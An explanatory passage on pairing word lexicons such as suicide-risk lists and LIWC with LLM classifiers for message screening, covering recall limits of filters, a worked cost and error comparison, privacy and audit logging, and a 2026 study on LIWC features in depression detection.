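An organisation can run an LLM on every message and add a short list of phrases that always raise a flag. Low (2024), in *Speech and text psychometrics*, describes the Suicide Risk Lexicon as a way to guarantee that a system flags certain high-risk language. This is useful because even good models, including GPT-4o, can miss obvious phrases. The list matches only the exact forms it contains, so it can miss a phrase with a typing mistake.

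The organisation can also use the lexicon as a first screen, as Low and colleagues suggest, and send only matching messages to the LLM. This could work well with a lexicon for teenagers that includes slang and emoji. In *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents*, that lexicon found suicide-related text better than LLMs given a few examples, on 171,468 labelled phone entries. But *In their own words*, which applied it to text from the days before teenagers went into hospital, reports that it doesn't distinguish active intent from jokes or exaggeration. An LLM could make that distinction for the entries that match.

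A filter limits everything after it, because the LLM can't find a message it never receives:

overall recall = share of true cases that pass the filter × share of those that the LLM flags

If a lexicon filter passes 80% of true cases to an LLM, overall recall can't exceed 80%, even if the LLM is perfect. Crisis Text Line's original word list, used as a filter, would have kept the message "I am walking towards the bridge" from reaching the LLM.

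Suppose that 100,000 of a company's 10 million messages are angry. An LLM flags 90% of the angry messages it reads and 1% of the calm ones. A broad lexicon would pass 80,000 angry and 920,000 calm messages to it. Alternatively, a short list of phrases that always raise a flag would match 5,000 angry messages and 1,000 calm ones. If the LLM's error rates stay the same for every group of messages, the results are:

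| | Messages the LLM reads | Angry messages found | Angry messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 10 million | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 |
| Broad lexicon first, then LLM | 1 million | 72,000 | 28,000 | 9,200 |
| LLM plus short list | 10 million | 90,500 | 9,500 | 99,990 |

The filter cuts the LLM's fees by 90%. This saves $37,800 with a model that costs $42,000 for all the messages, but only about $470 with one that costs $525. With the filter, the system also misses 18,000 more angry messages. The reduction in false alarms may be worth more than the lower fees, since avoiding 89,800 of them at $2 per review saves about $180,000. That saving would probably be smaller in practice, because calm messages that contain angry words are harder to classify and the LLM would wrongly flag more than 1% of them.

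The filter also keeps nine million messages away from the LLM's provider. But the messages it sends are likely to be the most sensitive, so the company still needs a processor contract and a lawful way to transfer them. Before relying on a filter, the company should check a random sample of the messages it held back.

In a two-stage system, only the lexicon's decisions can be recomputed. A clerk can use the word list to show why a phrase raised an automatic flag or why the filter held a message back. If the LLM made the final decision, the company has to defend it like any other LLM output. The log should therefore record which stage decided each case.

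### Adding LIWC scores to a modern model

Researchers also feed lexicon counts into neural systems, hoping to make predictions more accurate or easier to explain. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the counts improve accuracy. One member of the team, Ryan Boyd, helped develop LIWC-22. The study classified 777 participants as depressed or not, using five collections of English and Chinese interviews and recordings.

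The team added LIWC scores to two sets of features from modern neural networks. The first combined speech features with transcript embeddings, and the second came from a speech model trained to capture meaning as well as sound. Adding LIWC raised the average macro-F1 by 0.002 for the first set and lowered it by 0.008 for the second.

To test whether these small changes came from what participants had said, the team gave each participant someone else's LIWC scores. The real scores did better than the swapped ones by 0.008 with the first set of features and worse by 0.001 with the second. Real transcript embeddings did better than swapped ones by 0.082, so the test can detect effects much larger than the one found for LIWC.

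This doesn't prove LIWC adds nothing. With only five collections, the main test could not produce a p-value below 2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.0625, so no result could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Yeh and colleagues also used fixed features instead of fine-tuning the networks, and much of the information came from speech. A company that scores written messages should run its own comparison before paying for a LIWC licence to improve its model.

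LIWC was more useful for describing the participants' language. In both collections of English interviews, depressed participants tended to use more words about negative feelings, the body, and risk or death. The patterns were less consistent in the other three collections. A company could similarly report, for example, that the messages its model flags contain twice as many negative words as the rest. That would help a manager understand the flagged messages as a group, but it would not explain why the model flagged any one message, because the model did not calculate its score from those counts.
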